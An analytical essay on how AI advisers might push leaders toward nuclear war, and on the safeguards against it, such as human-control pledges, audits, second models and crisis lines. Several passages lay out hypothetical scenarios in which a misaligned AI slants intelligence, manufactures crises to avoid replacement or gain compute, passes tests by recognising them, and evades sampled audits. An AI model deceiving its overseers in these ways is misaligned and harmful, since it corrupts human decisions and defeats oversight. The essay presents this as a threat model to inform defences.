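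An AI that is bad at predicting its effect on a leader could be more dangerous than one that is good at it. Suppose an AI wants to keep a president worried but does not want a war. The president would strike at an estimated 60 per cent chance of attack, so the AI tries to hold the estimate at 55. If the estimate typically misses that target by 5 points in either direction, it has about a 16 per cent chance of ending up above 60, compared with less than 1 per cent if it typically misses by 2 points.

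The breaches that Panda mentions were detected, which suggests that a deceptive adviser might not stay hidden for long. But nobody can count the cases that testers missed. A model might also behave well because it recognised a test, and testers would then learn little about what it would do in a real crisis.

Discovering a hostile AI during a crisis could increase the danger instead of ending it. Panda points out that officials might have no firm proof of who was behind the AI and might conclude that the enemy controlled it. If an American president learned that someone had slanted a month of reports on Russian forces, for example, Russia would be the obvious suspect, and the president could have another reason to fear an attack.

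### Why an AI would want a nuclear crisis

A nuclear war would be an odd thing for a misaligned AI to want. AI models run in data centres that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and engineers, and few factories make advanced chips. RAND's researchers thought an AI would have to be able to survive without human maintainers before it could cause extinction. In their engineered-pandemic scenario, they wrote that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The point applies even more to nuclear war, because the explosions would also destroy some of the power stations and data centres.

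An AI patient enough to slant reports for years should also avoid a war that would destroy it, because a long-term aim gives it reason to protect itself. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) argues that people fight wars in order to survive, and that risk and reward are entirely different for a digital system, so an AI might not care whether a war destroyed it. This may be true of an AI with a short horizon, such as GPT-5.2 on the last turn of one of Payne's simulated crises. An AI that somehow treated a real crisis as a contest with a deadline would have no use for electricity after the deadline.

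More plausibly, an AI could benefit from the fear of war, because a few tense weeks could be enough to keep it in service. For example, the Pentagon might plan to replace its main analysis model next week. If the model's reports suggest that China may be about to move against Taiwan, officials will probably delay the change to avoid learning new software during a crisis.

In Panda's larger version of this scenario, two nuclear-armed states are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computing power behind it, and their plans threaten the data centres that an AI relies on. By creating a crisis between them, the AI might distract both governments or turn them against each other. It could, for example, plant false evidence, or attack one side's computers and make the other look responsible.

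An AI might also gain bargaining power, because officials who feel threatened tend to want better information quickly. They might give the system more data, more computing power and fewer restrictions, and later find it hard to do without. Exaggerating a rival's progress in AI would have a similar effect, but it would also be risky. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to attack first.

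| What the AI is trying to secure | What it might lead officials to believe | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before its replacement | The situation is too dangerous for a change of system | A crisis lasts longer |
| More computing power | The enemy is ahead in AI | A faster arms race, perhaps a preventive attack |
| Freedom from regulation | The other side is cheating on an agreement | The agreement collapses |
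| The safety of its data centres | A first strike would certainly fail | A strike becomes less likely |
| Victory in a narrow contest | A first strike would certainly work | A strike becomes more likely |

Only the last of these aims requires a nuclear attack. An AI that wanted to protect its data centres might even save millions of lives by misleading a president who was about to strike. It would still be manipulating the president, and the same system might later hide a real threat because the truth could lead to war.

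The plausibility of the whole argument therefore depends heavily on how one words the last premise. With invented figures, someone might put the chance of a lasting unintended aim at 20 per cent. If the AI has one, the chance that officials trust it might be 80 per cent, the chance that it then predicts them well enough 70 per cent, and the chance that nobody detects it in time 50 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an actual nuclear crisis serves its aim, the result is

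0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 180. If the AI could instead benefit from any false belief about nuclear danger, the last figure might be 60 per cent, and the result rises to about 1 in 30. Most of that extra risk comes from systems that would rather avoid a war but might cause one by misjudging how frightened leaders had become.

### A slant spread over thousands of reports

A patient AI would have little need for outright lies. Two summaries of the same satellite photographs show how much it could do with emphasis:

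- Two launchers left the garrison on Tuesday, as they usually do before the spring exercise. Cloud has covered the area since then.
- Two launchers left the garrison on Tuesday. Their present location is unknown.

Every sentence in both versions could be true, so an editor who checked the second against the photographs would find no mistake, and might even prefer it because it is shorter. If a model tended to choose the second version, its readers would grow more afraid, as happened in Moscow when the KGB's stations sent in one weak sign of war after another.

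An AI that drafts thousands of reports can keep such a slant very small, but an auditor who examined enough of them could still detect it. Suppose a fair summary would lead with the more alarming reading of an ambiguous event half the time, and the model does so 53 per cent of the time. An auditor with 100 reports would expect 50 alarming openings and find about 53. Chance typically produces a difference of about 5, so the auditor could not detect the slant. With 10,000 reports, the auditor would expect 5,000 and find about 5,300, while chance typically accounts for only about 50. A single office might therefore never notice the slant, but an auditor who pooled every office's records would find it easily. The auditor would first have to know what a fair summary looked like, however, and people may not agree on that when the subject is an enemy's intentions.

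A slant in an AI's advice would not prove that the AI had an aim, because models in the simulated crises favoured threats without any apparent purpose. Testers could look for an aim by giving a model the same documents twice, with a line added to one set saying that the model will be replaced if the month is quiet. A model with a slant but no aim should give the same estimate of the danger both times. If the estimate rose when the model's own future was at stake, the testers would have good reason to withdraw it. However, a model that recognised the test could pass by answering consistently.

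#### One model in many offices

If the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department all used copies of the same AI model, a president might hear the same slanted warning from all three and mistake it for three independent judgements.

Buying from several companies would help less than it seems if their models have similar leanings. CISS's *Artificial intelligence deterrence and the psychology of war* describes an experiment in which researchers put 640 scenarios about military intervention to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 100 times each. The estimated chance of victory and support at home had the most influence on whether the models recommended intervention, counting for roughly twice as much as civilian deaths, military casualties, economic costs or international condemnation. This pattern probably reflects what the models learned from human writing about war and does not suggest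 that they were coordinating. Still, an official who consulted all three might get advice with the same blind spot from each.

A slant could do more damage if copies of one model advised both sides. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to buy the same adviser, but India and Pakistan might both come to rely on a model from a foreign company. Assume that the model makes each government's estimate of an enemy attack 4 percentage points too high, and that each government's fear also rises by half of any rise in the other's, because it sees the other's forces go on alert. The extra fear on each side, x, is then

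x = 4 + 0.5x

which gives 8 points. If the model advised only one government, that government's fear would rise by about 5.3 points and its rival's by about 2.7. Slanting the advice to both sides doubles the total.

Sharing a model could also make a crisis safer. If the model were accurate, both governments would start from a similar picture of events and be less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that highly capable AI might reduce wars caused by misperception and help monitor arms control agreements. Leaders would have to trust the model for this to work, and they would place the same trust in a misaligned one.

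### Ordinary AI and ordinary psychology

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help to cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. They say it could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information.

Slovic is the psychologist who studied how people choose from a list of nuclear strikes, and Lin studies security and technology. In a 2020 chapter, Slovic and Lin distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slower thinking, which lets people imagine consequences outside their own experience. A crisis favours fast thinking, although a leader considering nuclear war needs the slower kind. People also feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, a bias called psychic numbing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*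 (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which this and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes.

Some leaders have fewer people around them to correct these mistakes. McDermott (2026) argues that authoritarian leaders are freer to act on their psychological tendencies, and identifies four biases that matter for nuclear decisions:

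- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, or expecting a plan to go more smoothly than similar plans have gone
- the illusion of validity, or feeling sure of a judgement because the evidence fits together neatly
- the prominence effect, or letting the goal that is easiest to defend, such as national security, outweigh everything else

A fluent AI summary could strengthen the illusion of validity even if it contained no errors, because such summaries are good at making evidence fit together neatly.

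Slovic and Lin's argument is easier to accept than the argument about misaligned AI because it makes fewer assumptions. It assumes that leaders rely on AI and make ordinary human mistakes, and there is good evidence of both. The false report about the Chinese ship fits it well. The two arguments are compatible, since a misaligned AI would exploit the same human weaknesses, which might be easier than using forged data.

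An honest AI that makes mistakes and a misaligned AI call for somewhat different defences. A reviewer who checks every tenth report in full will find roughly a tenth of the honest AI's serious errors. A misaligned AI that worked out the pattern could put its falsehoods in the other nine, and the reviewer would find none. Choosing the reports at random would fix this weakness without requiring more checks. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* explains that Slovic wants governments to make nuclear use less likely now while working to abolish the weapons. His approach is more radical and would help in both cases.

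#### Overconfidence in a first strike

Calabria's argument covers both honest and deceptive systems. He fears that AI will make leaders overconfident, especially in a crisis, and that they will think an enemy's nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they are. In the threshold model, this belief lowers the loss leaders expect from striking first, so a smaller fear of attack is enough to justify a strike.

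A small exaggeration by an AI could make a surprise attack look much more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose an enemy has 200 missile launchers, and an AI tells the president that an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The president would expect two to survive, with about a 13 per cent chance that none would. If the true figure is 4 percentage points lower, at 95 per cent, about ten launchers would be left to retaliate, five times as many as expected, and the chance of destroying them all would be below 1 in 20,000.

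Geist and Lohn's work gives reasons to doubt any such promise. Even if an AI knows exactly where a mobile launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the attacking missile is in flight. RAND's model suggested that an attacker would need three of the large American W88 warheads, each with a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher. Calabria accepts that the American arsenal can still survive an attack and retaliate, but he is concerned about what happens as AI gets better at finding targets.

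Calabria also disagrees, in effect, with RAND's workshop participants about how the danger will change. They expected the risk to peak just after AI acquired a new ability, when people did not yet understand its errors, and to fall as the technology matured. He expects a more powerful AI to make fewer mistakes but to mislead people more effectively when it does mislead them. The participants are probably right about a system that aims to give accurate answers. But if the system is misaligned, years of accurate reports would make a president more likely to believe a false promise about a first strike.

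A government could test some of these promises in peacetime. If a company says that its AI can find Russian submarines, the US Navy can test the system on American ones, whose positions it already knows. Failure would be a strong reason to distrust the system, but success would be harder to interpret. Russian submarines sound different and use other waters, and a deceptive system would have good reason to do well in the exercise.

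## The rule that a human must decide on nuclear use

Governments have responded to the risk of AI in nuclear weapons mainly by promising that a human will decide whether to use them. If governments keep that promise, a misaligned AI cannot launch missiles by itself, but it can still influence a president's decision by telling them which threats to take seriously.

### What governments have promised

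The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shanahan points out that the paper contains no reference to AI.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention the work of informing that decision.

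| Commitment | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision | Political promise |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |

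Paul Dean, a State Department official, called the three allies' promise a "clear and strong commitment" and invited China and Russia to match it, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. But any later government could abandon the promise without breaking a treaty. The reference to informing decisions has also proved easy to drop. Shanahan notes that American officials included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

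In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it. Both texts mainly address what happens after a president has decided.

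### United Nations votes and the 2026 summit

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

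The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

Britain and France opposed the resolution even though its preamble quotes their promise. They may have objected to other parts, such as the statement that only abolishing nuclear weapons can guarantee safety. The United States explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI by warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

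Member states partly recognised the problem with advice in the resolution's preamble, where they expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading AI outputs. But their demands apply to command systems, which would not normally include a chatbot on a president's phone or an analyst's writing assistant. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

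On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep all weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. Xi said its development should be "always under human control", but he was speaking about AI in general, not making a promise about nuclear weapons. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

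The practical results were modest. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange planned for November. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted that the rivals could take "aggressive action together".

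A week before the summit, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed open questions, including how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. A working incident channel could help. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026, for example, Washington could have used the channel to explain that they were sent there because of a chatbot's mistake.

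### What the rule leaves open

A president could be misled by AI into ordering a nuclear strike without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human would still have made the decision. For example, the president might read an AI-written summary of reports that other AI systems selected, along with a list of options that software has ranked. After thinking it over, the president might reject two of the options and order a strike on a country that was not planning to attack.

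The 2022 promise also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision, but the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much a person must do. People were involved throughout the Chinese ship episode, from the analyst's question to the preparations for boarding. Requiring human involvement offers little protection if a person only has to approve a document.

Shanahan argued more broadly in the Arms Control Association's journal that the growing agreement about launch decisions overshadows the harder problem that AI in many connected systems may give leaders false confidence in what they know. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. A list of approved nuclear systems would therefore miss many of the places where AI can affect a leader's judgement.

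He wants military and intelligence leaders to trace these influences now, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. A useful study would start with a sentence a president might read, such as "the enemy has dispersed its missiles", and work back to every sensor, model and person that contributed to it.

In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decision to use them. The commander's statement does not mean that an AI recommends strikes. His predecessor had promised a year earlier that AI would remain "subordinate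 to the authority and accountability vested in humans", but Strategic Command could keep that promise while relying on AI for most of its information.

Messmer suggests strengthening the rules by extending the Biden-Xi promise to every nuclear-armed state, through separate national statements if a joint one is impossible. A proposal from the European Leadership Network goes further and would halt the integration of high-risk AI until states agree on a way to judge the risks. A commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council is more sceptical about outside restrictions. It describes AI as already in use or planned for purposes including improving Russia's missile warning system, and favours having each military tell other states what it intends.

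A halt would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily find out which software helped write a secret assessment, and no government would let a rival search its president's chat history.

Human control over launch is still worth having. Petrov could doubt a false alarm in 1983, whereas an automatic launch system would have given nobody that chance. In the simulated North Korean crisis, about two-thirds of the people advised by an apparently reliable AI refused its recommendation to strike. The rule gives leaders a chance to refuse, but they also need better grounds for refusing.

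### Labels and checks against the sources

Staff could label each claim in a briefing to show whether an AI produced it and whether a person has checked it. Software could record much of this automatically, at little cost. The record would be harder to maintain if analysts copied text from one system to another or retyped an answer from a private chatbot.

The evidence on simple labels is discouraging. In a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labeling a news headline AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false. Officials might react differently to intelligence, but if they didn't, a label would make them doubt a correct warning as much as a mistaken one. A more specific label, like the one suggested for the ship report, would at least give readers something to check.

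A label also can't reveal a report that the AI left out, so someone has to go back to the raw intelligence. The safest method is for an analyst to answer the question from the photographs and intercepts before seeing the AI's version. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship are the best real example of checking, although they began with the finished report. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that people judge an AI's advice better when they can see the evidence.

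Such checks need skilled people with the right clearances, and there are too few to recheck everything. Staff could start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. Suppose a president puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and would order a strike at 60. A briefing might contain 40 claims, of which only three could move the estimate by 10 points. Analysts should check those three first. Checking only those three would miss a slight slant spread across the other 37, which is a reason to audit large numbers of reports in peacetime.

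### Second opinions from separate models

A government could give the same raw material to models from different companies and compare their answers. This costs more, but the bigger difficulty is that separate models may make the same mistake.

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including the same Cold War books and the same errors. Some developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. People who rate answers may reward the same confident style at every company. If every model reads the same forged document, building them separately makes little difference.

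Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in 2025. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

The hypothetical warning system described earlier detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. A president who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack should raise that estimate to 83 per cent after a warning. Now suppose a second system also gives a warning.

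| How the second system behaves | False alarms it repeats, out of 20 | Estimate after both warn |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent | 1 | 99% |
| It repeats 60 per cent of the first system's false alarms | 12 | 88% |

A president who assumed the two systems were independent would feel almost certain that the alarm was real when the chance of a false alarm was still about one in eight.

A rules-based program might be a better check than a second language model. Messmer distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow fixed steps and always reach the same answer from the same data, from neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to explain or repeat. A simple rules-based program could count the missile launchers outside their bases and compare the total with previous years. It would miss anything its designers had not thought of, but it would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as a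 language model.

### Assigned dissenters

A leader can also appoint someone to argue against the prevailing assessment, a more limited arrangement than multiple advocacy. This requires little apart from time and can bring out evidence that everyone else has explained away.

In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to challenge accepted views, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Leaders may ignore a dissenter who is right if they regard the objections as routine.

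An AI could write objections within seconds, but a model that misread the evidence when drafting the assessment may misread it again when arguing the other side. The imaginary advisers that models created in the Taiwan game agreed far too readily. AI objections would be more useful as questions for a human dissenter who could read the raw intelligence.

### Limits on AI during a crisis

Governments could bar AI from certain tasks once a nuclear crisis begins. Staff might still use it to translate intercepted calls and sort photographs, but not to estimate the chance of an attack or rank nuclear options. This would reduce the opportunity for fast persuasion but would not address slow distortion, because leaders would enter the crisis with beliefs that AI may already have shaped.

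People who suddenly lose an AI may also perform worse than people who never had one. A 2025 study followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other factors may have contributed to the fall. Still, an intelligence agency that plans to switch off its AI in a crisis would be wise to have its analysts practise without it.

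Restrictions on chatbot use would also be hardest to enforce on the president, the most important user, because nobody can easily cut off a president's access the way they could a duty officer's. Advisers could at least agree with the president beforehand that the national security adviser must see any private AI advice before anyone acts on it.

### Direct contact between leaders

A leader who distrusts an assessment of the enemy can contact the enemy directly. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an American attack, so General Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming. Milley later told Congress that he had wanted to reduce the tension. Such contact can correct a false belief in the other capital, which checks at home cannot do.

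A crisis line costs little, but it helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The other side may also lie, as Soviet officials did about the missiles in Cuba. AI adds the risk of a forged voice or video, so a crisis line needs a reliable way to confirm who is speaking. The line between Washington and Moscow, created in 1963, carries written messages, which give leaders time to translate and think.

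Direct contact and checks against raw sources seem the most valuable of these measures, because both bring in information that the AI has not shaped. Labels, extra models and dissenters mainly help people decide what to check. None of the experiments behind them involved leaders in a real nuclear crisis.

### Company and European rules on manipulation

AI companies could reduce the danger before a government buys their models. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company considered this an early approach that needed more research.

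Such a threshold requires tests like DeepMind's experiments on chatbots with hidden aims, but those experiments measured average effects on members of the public. A model with a modest average effect might still mislead one frightened leader, and no experiment with volunteers can establish how likely that is.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, published in 2023, had included the category and defined its highest level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, including its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

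Those rules can catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, but they are poorly suited to private advice given to a president. OpenAI reserved the revised framework for severe, new and measurable risks whose harm would be sudden or irreversible. Persuasion usually works too slowly and diffusely to qualify. An AI adviser that persuaded a president to launch a nuclear attack would cause sudden and irreversible harm, but nobody knows how to measure that risk well.

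The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to naming the problem. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, and its definition covers the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

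The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company might therefore have to assess the public version of a model for manipulation, while the Act would not cover a modified version used by a defence ministry. Governments could close that gap by requiring the same tests in their contracts, with questions about missiles and alerts instead of investments and health supplements.

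### The case for AI advice

Leaders also misjudge each other without AI, and the case for using it is that a well-tested system might correct some of their mistakes. On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis, Carter described the September estimate incorrectly to Kennedy, and nobody in the room corrected him. An AI assistant with access to the document could have found the right passage in seconds.

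Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when the risk of nuclear use is greatest. He also warns that unaddressed flaws could raise that risk "subtly and without warning". The Nuclear Threat Initiative says AI might improve early warning by identifying an attack faster and describing it more accurately. Commanders might respond by demanding faster decisions instead of giving leaders the extra time, so governments would have to protect that time deliberately.

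Some evidence suggests that AI can improve judgements about the future. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to make forecasts, giving some a language model to help them and others a much weaker one. The stronger model improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The forecasts covered ordinary subjects whose answers were soon known, and none was about a nuclear attack.

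A second system can help most when it disagrees with the first. In the warning example, a president who began at 20 per cent would reach 83 per cent after the first system gave a warning, and might order a strike. If an equally accurate, independent system then reported no attack, the estimate should return to 20 per cent. But if the second system repeated 60 per cent of the first one's false alarms, its report of no attack would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because it would give that report less often when the first alarm was false. The estimate should then fall only to about 37 per cent, which is still well below the 60 per cent at which the leader in the threshold model would strike.

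A false reassurance could also be disastrous, especially for a country whose missiles might not survive an attack. A country with submarines safely at sea is at less risk because it can still retaliate after waiting. It could start by using AI to look for errors in human warnings, and compare the AI's record with that of human reviewers over several years of exercises and real false alarms. If the AI rejected genuine warnings in the exercises more often than the reviewers did, the government would have a clear reason not to use it.
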